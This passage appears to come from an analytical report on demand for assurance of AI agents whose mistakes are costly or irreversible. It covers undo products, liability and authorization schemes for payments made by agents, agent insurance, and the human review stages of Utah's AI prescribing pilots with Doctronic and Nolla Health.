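Undo for agents is still a young field. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and calls rollback "the rarest capability". Research systems include GoEX, which manages saved states and undo, and AgentRewind, which returns a long task to an earlier checkpoint. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) notes that such systems keep the recovery record inside the running software that wrote it. A failure in that software could also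 destroy the record, much as PocketOS lost its ordinary backups along with its database.

In August 2025, the data security company Rubrik announced Agent Rewind, a commercial product that tracks what agents do and lets customers reverse changes to applications and data. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025) reports that Rubrik developed it because companies could not fully see what their agents were doing. That is as much a monitoring problem as an undo problem. In October 2025, Rubrik launched Agent Cloud, which combines undo with monitoring, real-time restrictions and tools for making agents more accurate.

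Rubrik's figures don't isolate the demand for undo. On AWS Marketplace, the price of Rubrik Security Cloud, the company's main platform, depends on the contract's length and terms. EconoTimes' *Rubrik Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Subscription Growth Slows* (2026) gives quarterly revenue of $461.5 million, up from $350.2 million a year earlier, but that covers the whole company, whose backup business is older than its agent products. Replit's charge for storing a longer database history is more informative, because customers who pay it are choosing a longer recovery window.

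### When undo raises the demand for assurance

Better undo can make a pre-action check more valuable. In the earlier payment example, a check was worth nothing once a mistake cost so much that the company kept its clerk even with the check. The table shows how the check's value changes as undo improves, starting from a $10,000 loss per mistake. It uses the same rates as before (a $20 saving per success, 2% errors, 80% of them caught) and leaves out the cost of reviewing alarms.

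| Share of the loss that undo recovers | Remaining loss per error | Without a check, the company... | Value of the check per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | keeps the clerk | $0 |
| 80% | $2,000 | keeps the clerk | $11.60 |
| 90% | $1,000 | keeps the clerk | $15.60 |
| 95% | $500 | uses the agent | $8.00 |
| 99% | $100 | uses the agent | $1.60 |

Partial undo makes the check worth buying because the agent is worth using when a company has both. Once undo is nearly complete, the agent is worth using without the check, which loses most of its value. Claude Code's automated check fits the bottom of the table, since it skips edits that version control can reverse. A vendor of checks should therefore expect undo to increase sales for actions that companies now consider too dangerous to delegate, and to reduce sales for actions they already delegate.

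The company also has to know how much of a loss its undo system can recover. If it believes the share is 99% but it is actually 80%, it will use the agent without a check and lose $20.40 per task on average.

How an undo system affects demand for monitoring depends on the length of the recovery window. Suppose that without a monitoring tool, people notice errors after ten days on average, with the same chance each day. They would notice about 18% of errors within a 48-hour window like Railway's, 50% within Replit's standard seven days, and 94% within its extended 28 days. If undoing an error in time saves $1,000, a tool that finds every error within an hour saves an extra $820 or so per error with the 48-hour window, $500 with seven days, and $60 with 28 days. A short window therefore creates demand for monitoring that didn't exist when the action was irreversible. Lengthening the window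 removes most of that demand, unless later work makes the saved state unsafe to restore.

Undo also needs testing, which evaluation vendors could sell. Testing only whether an agent can book a room won't show whether it can recover safely when a booking goes wrong. In Sah and colleagues' main experiment, which used two small models, agents completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation went missing on tasks they could otherwise do, they recovered safely only 47% of the time. Commercial models also did worse at recovering than at completing tasks.

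## Payments made by agents

If a card purchase goes wrong, the customer's bank can take the money back from the seller through a chargeback. Most other payment methods offer nothing similar. The payment method can therefore determine whether an agent's mistake is compensable or irreversible, even when the agent, the item and the price are the same. This makes payments a good place to look for an effect of irreversibility on demand for assurance tools.

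### One $500 mistake, paid three ways

Suppose a customer in the United States asks an agent to buy a camera lens, and the agent spends $500 on one that doesn't fit the customer's camera. The seller ships what the agent ordered and refuses a refund.

A customer whose agent paid by credit card could argue that nobody authorised the purchase, but would probably lose. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, a purchase is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The customer has a better chance by claiming not to have accepted the goods, which Regulation Z also allows. The customer must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and the issuer then has at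 most 90 days to resolve the dispute. Visa's rules generally allow 120 days for a dispute. If the customer wins, the seller bears the loss in practice.

An instant bank transfer gives the customer much less protection. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, allows 60 days to report an error, but an agent buying the wrong lens isn't an error by the bank. Goodwin explains that if a customer gave the agent account credentials, the law presumes the customer authorised its transfers, even those outside its instructions. The two American instant payment networks, RTP and FedNow, treat a completed payment as final. The customer's bank can ask for the money back but can't force the recipient's bank to return it. Even a payment nobody authorised may bind a business customer if its bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith.

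The third option is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer aims to keep worth one dollar. With Coinbase's x402 protocol, a website requests payment and the agent sends back a signed stablecoin payment, which transfers the money immediately. According to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, another law firm's analysis, x402 gives nobody a right to reverse the payment. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they mostly do so at the request of courts or law enforcement.

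| | Credit card | Instant bank transfer | Stablecoin over x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders the wrong item | Customer can dispute the charge, with an uncertain result | No right to a refund from the bank | No right to reverse the payment |
| Seller never ships | Customer has a strong case for a chargeback | Customer has to pursue the seller | Customer has to pursue the seller |
| Time limit | 60 days from the statement (Regulation Z), generally 120 days (Visa) | 60 days, but only for errors that Regulation E covers | None, as there is no dispute process |
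| Who usually bears the loss | Seller if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the customer | Customer | Customer |

Debit cards fall in between. Their networks allow chargebacks, but the right under Regulation Z to dispute charges for goods the buyer did not accept covers only credit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

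Cards have the largest advantage over other payment methods when the seller is at fault, and a smaller one when the agent is. Goodwin's example is an agent that books a flight within all the customer's limits, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket is useless, but the airline sold exactly what the agent asked for. A card payment for that ticket could be almost as hard to recover as a stablecoin payment.

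### A chargeback moves the loss

A successful chargeback restores the customer's money by taking it from the seller. Suppose an agent orders the wrong thing in 2% of $500 purchases, a pre-action check catches 80% of these mistakes, card customers win 60% of their disputes, and the seller can't resell the goods. By the earlier value formula, the check is worth $8 per purchase to a customer who pays in stablecoins and $3.20 to one who pays by card. For card purchases it is also worth $4.80 to the seller, so its total value is $8 with either payment method.

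The total falls if the seller gets the lens back and can resell it. It rises if disputes bring further costs, and Goodwin warns that payment processors may penalise or drop sellers with too many chargebacks. Looking only at what customers spend would therefore be misleading. Reversible payments could mainly change who wants to buy the check.

They may also give the incentive to the wrong party. Paying by card shifts some of the risk from the customer, who knows which camera the lens was for, to the seller, who sees only the order. The seller would want a record of what the customer asked for, to catch a mistake before shipping or to win the dispute afterwards. According to Goodwin, large sellers can use contracts to pass this risk to the company that provides the agent, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

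### How payment schemes record the customer's authority

Several groups have designed such records. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), a summary of a June 2026 discussion, counts four major standards that appeared within a year, each handling a different layer of the payment.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, separates permission to buy from permission to pay. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy what is in the cart, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. The seller signs the cart, and both mandates include a hash, a code computed from the signed cart, so a later change to the item or price would be obvious.

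If the customer is present, they see the final cart and approve it, which is a human pre-action check. If the customer is absent, they approve a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs a cart itself. The seller and the payment companies must check that the cart is within the limits, using ordinary code rather than a language model, so their check doesn't share the model's weaknesses. The agent can't reuse a permission unless the earlier attempt was rejected, which guards against buying twice.

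If the customer's limits were a 50 mm lens for $500 or less from an approved seller, a lens with the wrong mount for their camera would pass. The seller's software would have to reject the order if the customer had also specified the mount. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, but someone still has to think of the lens mount beforehand.

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to FBT Gibbons, its three signed parts identify the agent as approved, link it to a customer and protect the payment details. Visa also compares each agent's purchase with the customer's limits, such as an instruction to buy a certain pair of shoes for no more than $100 (Visa, *Security and Trust*). Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a single record of the customer's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent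 co-developed with Google* adds that each company sees only the parts it needs. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol is simpler and uses a payment token that works only for one seller and one cart total, and the AI model never sees the customer's card details.

The last column of the table is an inference from these descriptions.

| Scheme | What it can prove | Would it stop the wrong lens? |
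|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The customer approved this cart, or it met limits the customer approved | Only if the customer notices the mistake or the limits rule it out |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent acted for a known customer | No, if the price is within the limit |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | What the customer instructed and what the agent bought | Only if the recorded instructions rule it out |
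| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | The token was for this seller and this total | No |

All four therefore give better evidence of permission than of understanding. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, from the newsletter of the software vendor TinyFish, points out that nobody has to record why the agent chose one option over another.

A customer who gives an agent $3,000 for a holiday has approved a budget, but perhaps not a non-refundable hotel. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a newer standard that records which terms of sale the agent accepted and holds riskier purchases until a person approves them. An irreversible purchase could therefore need approval when a refundable one would not.

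### Who pays when the agent misreads a valid instruction

Visa added rules for agents' purchases in April 2026. As quoted by TinyFish, they make the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". They also require defined instructions, an identity check, and that order confirmations be kept for 120 days. FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules, so responsibility for an agent's Mastercard payment has to be decided under rules written for people.

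Customers who are responsible for a purchase can still complain about the goods, as can people who buy the wrong lens themselves. But neither network has published a dispute category for an agent's mistake. According to TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*, a customer who denies making an agent's purchase goes through the same Visa process as for any other online purchase.

AP2 doesn't settle who pays either. According to the summary in *Protocol Deep Dive*, an earlier version of the specification included an illustrative liability table that covered agents choosing the wrong item. Version 0.2 explains how to verify the mandates as evidence but leaves resolving disputes to others.

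Suresh, who runs agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, explains in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the card issuer generally carries the fraud risk if the agent and its payment token are properly authenticated. Suresh sees no such clear answer about who is liable when an agent misunderstands its instructions. Without a signed record of what the customer wanted, issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

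Better records could make it harder for customers to get their money back when an agent misreads their instructions. If the agent buys the wrong lens but the customer's signed limits allow it, the seller can use those limits to defeat the dispute. The customer still has chargeback rights on the card, but they are less useful than before. Sellers therefore have a reason to buy record-keeping tools even though these do nothing to reduce the agent's mistakes.

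American Express has gone furthest in promising to cover agents' mistakes. In April 2026, it announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by registered agents' errors, provided the agent sends American Express the customer's authenticated instructions. The promise applies "in the future". American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the specifications for registering agents as still under development, and the company hasn't announced a separate price. Suresh points out that the promise covers the cardholder but doesn't settle what the seller will lose.

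This protection is for credit cards, the most recoverable of the three payment methods. If irreversibility alone drove demand, protection against agents' errors would probably appear first for stablecoins. A card company already has customers, a dispute department and a fee on each purchase, so it may offer protection to encourage people to shop with agents. Nobody has a similar role when an agent pays a website directly.

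Officials want businesses to bear more of these losses. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies remain responsible for what their agents do (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). In November, a New York enforcement attorney told a panel covered by PYMNTS that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Neither statement changes the law, but if courts or regulators adopted the attorney's view, AI providers would have a much stronger reason to test and monitor their shopping agents.

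### The Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026, would let customers buy protection whatever the payment method. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jobs by what the customer has to hand over before anyone can check the result. If an agent makes a set of slides, the customer risks only the fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator has compared the slides with the signed agreement, then pays the agent's provider or refunds the customer.

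If an agent is to trade or exchange money, the customer has to hand over that money as well as the fee, and holding the fee in escrow doesn't protect the money. An underwriter can agree to cover the loss of this money in return for a premium. The underwriter may require the provider to put up collateral, which the provider forfeits if the agent fails in a way the policy covers.

Hua and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The provider charges a $2 fee, and the underwriter asks the customer for a $0.20 premium and the provider for $1 of collateral. If the agent loses the $10 and the policy covers all of it, the customer gets back the fee and the $10. The collateral covers $1 of the loss and the underwriter pays the other $9, so the underwriter breaks even on the premium if one job in 45 fails. If the customer declines to pay the premium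 or the provider refuses to put up collateral, the job can go ahead only if the customer accepts the full risk.

Once a job is covered, the underwriter, rather than the customer, can approve the release of the money. This could reduce the need for human approval, but the underwriter then has to know how often the agent fails.

Hua and colleagues tested the mechanism on 5,000 simulated jobs. The median payment was about $55, the average chance of failure was 15%, and a failure lost the whole payment. Customers bought cover if they estimated it would cost less than their expected loss. Providers agreed to post a very small collateral 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time if it equalled the payment. If the provider refused, half the customers went ahead without cover. Hua and colleagues chose these numbers for the test and did not fit them to real markets.

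When premiums equalled the underwriter's expected losses, customers chose cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. When premiums were twice as high, they chose cover for 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. These figures exclude premiums, so customers' total costs fell by less.

The underwriter ended up $1,412 in debt at the lower premium, and Hua and colleagues take this as proof that an underwriter needs to charge a markup. But by the simulation's formulas, that premium breaks even on average, so the debt may just be bad luck. A real underwriter would also have running costs to cover. The cost of misjudging risk is clearer. An underwriter that failed to recognise any risk charged no premium, attracted customers for 82% of jobs and finished $67,483 in debt.

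An underwriter has a strong reason to pay for evaluation of agents, perhaps stronger than any single customer has. Hua and colleagues consider estimating risk the main obstacle, ahead of the mechanics of payment. The simulation treats every uncovered failure as a total loss, so it can't show whether irreversibility raises demand. The standard also might not help the customer with the wrong lens, because the evaluator could find that the agent did its job if the signed agreement doesn't mention the lens mount.

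Escrow can also give a stablecoin payment a recovery window it wouldn't otherwise have. *RAILS* (2026) proposes a clearing system that could send instructions to an escrow account, an x402 payment or a company's ledger. If the seller's $500 stayed in escrow until the customer had tried the lens, the payment would be recoverable for those few days, so a quick alert about the mistake would be useful.

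### What people pay for protection

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of what customers, sellers or banks pay to protect agents' purchases on reversible and irreversible payment methods. The few available prices are for cards and concern fraud.

Visa has a programme that helps sellers show that a customer who claims fraud took part in the purchase. In April, Visa began charging a fee for each purchase that it qualifies as evidence through its authentication service, but its public notice doesn't give the amount (Visa, 2026). The day after the fee began, Visa launched another programme in the United States that rewards sellers for sending more data with online purchases. AlgeriaTech puts the reward at 0.05% of the payment for sending a device identifier, an internet address, an email address and a billing address. On the $500 lens, the reward would be $0.25. Both programmes apply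 to online purchases whether or not an agent makes them.

Reversibility has a price, though nobody charges for it separately. American sellers often pay 2% to 3% to accept a credit card, or $10 to $15 on a $500 lens, and a stablecoin transfer can cost much less. But the card fee also covers credit, rewards and fraud losses, so the difference doesn't show what people would pay to undo an agent's mistake.

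Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, launched in June 2026, applies spending limits to agents' card and stablecoin payments and guarantees settlement on both. The guarantee ensures that sellers are paid, but it doesn't help a customer whose agent bought the wrong thing. If Mastercard also sold an optional check on each purchase, at the same price for both payment methods, its sales would show whether card or stablecoin customers wanted the check more.

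Goodwin recommends that agents pause for confirmation when the seller, the amount or the payment method is unusual. A provider that follows this advice would check a first stablecoin payment more closely than a routine card payment, though perhaps only because the payment method is new. Goodwin also says that asking the customer to approve the terms of every purchase would reduce risk further but make the product less attractive.

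Surveys show that people want protection but not how much they would pay for it. Visa reports that 23% of American consumers in a May 2026 Harris Poll, which it commissioned, trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, and that 61% would if Visa secured the payment. Suresh reports a Worldpay survey in which 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase and 50% said fraud protection would make them trust it more. Both companies sell payment security, and respondents could say they wanted protection without having to pay for it.

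### Fraud, lost sales and model error

Current spending seems to address fraud and identity more than agents' mistakes. Visa presented its Trusted Agent Protocol as a way for sellers to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. Worldpay's product can already identify purchases made by agents, while Suresh expects scoring agents and supplying dispute evidence to become more important later. Mastercard cites figures showing that 78% of financial institutions expect agents to increase fraud significantly.

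Some sellers may want to identify agents simply to avoid losing sales. Banks screen online card payments for signs that a person is present, such as typing and a home internet connection. FBT Gibbons explains that an agent in a data centre can look suspicious, so the bank asks for a code sent by text message. The agent can't receive the code, so a legitimate purchase fails. If 10 such failures a month each cost a seller $50 in profit, a tool that prevented them would be worth $500 a month, even if no agent committed fraud or bought the wrong thing.

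Liability may explain why companies spend more on preventing fraud than on preventing agents' errors. Card issuers often bear fraud losses, so they have a reason to prevent them. When an agent misreads its instructions, the customer, the seller and the AI provider can each hope that someone else will pay. Visa's consultants say that purchases without a person present need new liability frameworks.

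The market is also young. In April, Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, described adoption of purchasing by agents as relatively limited. In July, Lumar (2026) found no verified case of an outside company using AP2 in production. Sellers already lose money to ordinary card fraud, but most have probably had few disputes over an agent's mistake.

Fraud and model error are partly linked, however. A customer who regrets a purchase can falsely claim that the agent misunderstood, which is believable only because agents do make such mistakes. The seller needs the same record of the customer's instructions whether the claim is false or honest. Model error therefore indirectly causes some of sellers' spending on fraud prevention.

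Irreversible payments could make identity checks more valuable too, because a customer can't reverse a stablecoin payment whether it went to a thief or paid for the wrong lens. Spending on fraud prevention therefore doesn't show that irreversibility is unimportant. But a check that identifies an agent gives little evidence about whether the agent will follow its instructions, so sales of identity checks shouldn't count as sales of AI assurance.

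Companies that use their own agents to pay approved suppliers would provide better evidence, because identity is much less of a problem for them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes cards made for such agents, some for a single purchase and others for a recurring budget. It notes that an agent can stay within its spending limit and still buy something it had no authority to buy. If these companies paid more to check bank transfers than card payments of the same size, the reason would more likely be irreversible model error than fraud.

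## AI prescribing in Utah

A doctor can stop a badly chosen drug but can't always reverse its effects on the patient, whereas a card company can refund a bad purchase. Utah is testing whether AI can make some prescribing decisions. The state normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and an industry's regulator can together relax particular rules for one company for a limited, supervised period, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

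The agreements with Doctronic and Nolla Health are the most informative. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health's AI has issued new ones for acne since October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other pilots that Utah added that month, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy.

### Renewals and new prescriptions

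The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's AI to renew 192 listed medications for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI looks for a more recent prescription with a different dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It sends a straightforward renewal to the pharmacy and refers anything complicated to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

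A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead gives the first threshold as 250 renewals of each drug class. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so that version would require 2,250 reviews in advance. The difference matters most for rarely requested drugs. If one renewal in 50 is for a blood thinner, the first 250 patients would include only about five who take one.

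Nolla's patients are adults with mild to moderate acne. They fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
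| Two, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and no serious adverse events. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, stage two covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600.

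### How the choice of drugs limits lasting harm

Nolla's AI prescribes only treatments that patients apply to the skin. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that any other medication goes to a clinician. The most common harm from an acne cream is irritation, which usually clears up once the patient stops using it. Isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth, can cause severe birth defects, so not letting the AI prescribe oral drugs removes the most obvious route to irreversible harm.

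The AI could still mistake another skin condition for acne and delay its diagnosis, and undertreated acne can leave permanent scars. Nolla checks in with patients every week, which gives it a chance to notice when a treatment isn't working.

Doctronic's list is far less cautious. Besides melatonin and vitamin E, it includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide. Renewing a blood thinner for someone with a new bleeding problem could kill them, but refusing to renew it could lead to a stroke, so a stricter check isn't necessarily safer for such drugs. A false alarm that delays a renewal could do far more harm than one in the earlier payment example, which wasted $3 of review time.

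The main protection is that the AI can only continue a drug and dose that a clinician has already chosen. That protection weakens if the patient's health has changed since then, and the AI's questions are meant to reveal such changes.

### What each stage can detect

Suppose the AI makes a harmful error for one patient in 1,000, with each patient's risk independent of the others. The chance of at least one such error among *n* patients is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, by the formula used earlier for irreversible calls.

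The last column of the table assumes that reviewing physicians recognise only half of these errors.

| Patients so far | Milestone | Chance that any harmful error has occurred | Chance that a physician has recognised one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | End of Nolla's stage one | 10% | 5% |
| 250 | End of Doctronic's advance review | 22% | 12% |
| 500 | End of Nolla's stage two | 39% | 22% |
| 1,250 | End of Doctronic's full review | 71% | 46% |

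An AI that makes a harmful error once in 1,000 cases would get through Nolla's first 500 patients without one about 61% of the time. The 95% agreement target doesn't help much, because it allows five disagreements in the first 100 patients. It could expose an AI that often picks the wrong cream, but not one whose dangerous mistakes are this rare. The target of no serious adverse events is also weak in stage one, because two physicians have already approved everything the patients receive.

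Testing before launch can be much better at detecting rare errors. Fadul said Nolla had first tried its system on more than 10,000 cases. If the system made one harmful error per 1,000 cases, testers would find about ten, provided that the cases resembled those of real patients and someone knew the right answers. Fadul didn't say what the tests found.

Reviewing a prescription after it is issued is more useful than an alert about a deleted database, because the patient takes the drug over weeks. Suppose a mistaken 90-day renewal is equally likely to injure the patient on any day, and the patient stops taking the drug as soon as a physician finds the mistake. If physicians review every case weekly, they find the mistake after 3.5 days on average and prevent about 96% of the injuries. Reviewing every case monthly would prevent about 83%. Reviewing only 10% of cases each month would miss nine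 in ten mistakes and prevent about 8% of the injuries.

On these assumptions, patients lose little protection when physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, but they lose most of their protection when physicians stop reviewing every case. But if the first dose of a drug can cause a severe reaction, only advance review helps.

A sample can still reveal a recurring error. If 10,000 prescriptions a month include ten harmful errors, a 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the errors. If the errors have a common cause, the company can then look for the other affected patients.

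### Results so far

The public results come from Doctronic's pilot and are limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where physicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic assessed the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

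All of this evidence came from a period when a licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal. It is reassuring about the AI and physicians working together, but it can't show how patients would fare without the physicians.

Doctronic's best-known figure is its claim, reported by Deseret News (2026), that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The proposal attached to the agreement traces this figure to a study of urgent care, not prescription renewals. The study covered 500 video or phone visits, and its authors include Doctronic's chief executive. Treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent-care patients usually have a new complaint, whereas someone renewing flecainide may need the AI to notice a slow change in an existing one. Even if the 99.2% rate held for renewals, there would be eight mismatches per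 1,000 patients, and the rate doesn't show how many would be dangerous.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The state will no longer be able to use that defence once the AI renews prescriptions by itself. KSL reports that the state had brought members of the board into the planning by the time of Nolla's pilot.

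### Who pays for the review

The companies appear to pay for oversight of their AI. Doctronic's network of physicians handles the cases that its AI refers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring, and Doctronic accepted the same term.

Neither company has published what a review costs. As a rough estimate, if each review takes two minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour, it costs $5. Doctronic could review 1,250 patients' first renewals for $6,250. Nolla would spend $3,000 on 600 reviews for its first 500 patients, because two physicians review each of the first 100. Both totals are small for a company that wants permission to prescribe, so an assurance vendor would have trouble competing with physicians on price at this scale.

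The calculation changes as the number of patients grows. Doctronic initially charges $4 per renewal, compared with $39 for a video visit with a physician. Gizmodo's *Utah Becomes First State to Let AI Prescribe Medication* predicts that insurance or an annual fee will replace the $4 charge. At $5 a review, checking every renewal costs more than the fee, while checking 10% costs an average of $0.50 per renewal. Doctronic therefore has a strong financial reason to reach the last phase.

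Nolla charges $4.99 a month in the pilot. Nolla Health has advertised its acne app with clinician oversight, available in more than 40 states, for $59 a month. The $54 difference suggests how much cheaper the company hopes prescribing can become with fewer clinicians involved. It is not the price of human review, because $4.99 is a discounted rate and the two subscriptions may cover different things.

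Doctronic provides much of the automated assurance itself. Its proposal describes a proprietary system that monitors for dangerous drug interactions and departures from medical guidelines, and a language model that reviews every conversation with a patient. This model may miss the same errors that the prescribing AI makes, a risk whenever one AI checks another. The only outside product that Doctronic promised to pay for verifies patients' identities. Similarly, in payments, companies are more willing to pay to verify who is behind a transaction than to check whether the AI has understood it.

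Independent evaluation may be growing. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the October pilots come with outside evaluators. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Nolla's agreement lets it share anonymised patient data with state-vetted auditors.

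### Malpractice cover

Doctronic's agreement doesn't require insurance. The company must have enough "financial resources" to run the system responsibly, but the agreement sets no amount. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the state's AI office or licensing division that arise from the pilot. Politico reported in January 2026 that the company had obtained a malpractice policy that covers its AI. The premium doesn't appear to be public, and neither does any insurance that Nolla has bought.

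The pilot can't measure the risk that matters most financially, so an insurer would have to set the premium largely from other evidence, such as tests, the list of drugs and claims against human prescribers. Suppose a serious injury costs $1 million in damages. Doctronic would have to collect its $4 fee 250,000 times to pay for one. Even with no other costs, the service can't break even unless such injuries happen less than once per 250,000 fees. At that rate, the chance of seeing one among 1,250 patients is about 0.5%.

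### Whether physicians keep looking

Advance review protects patients only if physicians examine what they approve. In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands hidden among routine ones. Physicians are professionally accountable for their decisions and may well do better, but neither company has published a test of whether its physicians catch planted errors.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that better AI can make each review less thorough. When errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain. The paper is theoretical and draws on other research for this point. It also cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less often valid.

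A physician would rarely see an error that occurs once in 1,000 reviews. At 30 reviews an hour, one would appear about every 33 hours. If errors occurred once in 10,000 reviews, one would appear about every 333 hours, or two months of full-time reviewing.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon treat this as an incentive problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. An employer can't easily see how carefully a reviewer works, and motivating the reviewer to pay attention gets more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a physician saves $2 worth of effort by skimming a case, and faces a penalty only if a missed error comes to light. If one case in 100 contains an error, the penalty must be at least $200 to make careful review worthwhile. The minimum rises to $2,000 if one case in 1,000 contains an error, and to $200,000 if one in 100,000 does.

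Malpractice suits can lead to penalties that large, and Utah has kept patients' right to sue. But the state agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on Doctronic's AI renewals, which removes one source of pressure on those clinicians.

Inattention would also distort the figures used to decide whether a pilot advances. A physician who approves everything agrees with the AI 100% of the time, so a high agreement rate could mean that the AI is good or that the reviewer isn't paying attention. The companies could find out which by having physicians decide some cases before seeing the AI's answer, or by planting errors to see whether physicians catch them. An evaluation vendor could sell either service.

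In Naito's model, the review workload is the number of cases times the review time per case, so it grows with the caseload. If the number of physicians stays the same and cases grow by 30% a year, switching from full review to a 10% sample delays overload by about nine years. If cases grow tenfold each year, as they might for a new app, the same switch delays it by one year.

### Notes that a doctor can correct

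AI-drafted clinical notes are easier to check than Doctronic's prescription renewals. A doctor who has just seen the patient knows what they discussed and can correct the draft before signing it. The physician who reviews a renewal sees mainly what the AI collected, and may not realise that it failed to ask about a recent fall. Naito's model also predicts less strain where a fixed medical staff uses AI, since the amount to review depends on a caseload the hospital controls.

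A doctor can easily have the AI redo a draft note before signing it, but not after. If the signed note lists the wrong dose of a blood thinner, another clinician may rely on it months later. An AI that drafts notes can therefore contribute to irreversible harm without treating anyone.

Many hospitals evaluate AI that only advises their staff, since staff who follow its advice can act irreversibly. Using a 2023 survey of American hospitals, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. These models mostly estimate risks, such as which patients are likely to deteriorate, and don't write notes. The survey didn't measure spending, and most of the hospitals got models from the supplier of their electronic records, which may include some of the testing in its price.

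### Irreversible harm, regulation and liability

Doctronic's agreement applies the same review phases to flecainide and vitamin E, so fear of lasting harm does not determine how much physicians review. Comparing the two companies shows no clear pattern either. Two physicians must review Nolla's creams in advance and only one must review Doctronic's blood thinners, but Doctronic's requirement to review every case covers more than twice as many patients. The state may have been stricter about advance review for Nolla because Nolla's AI issues new prescriptions.

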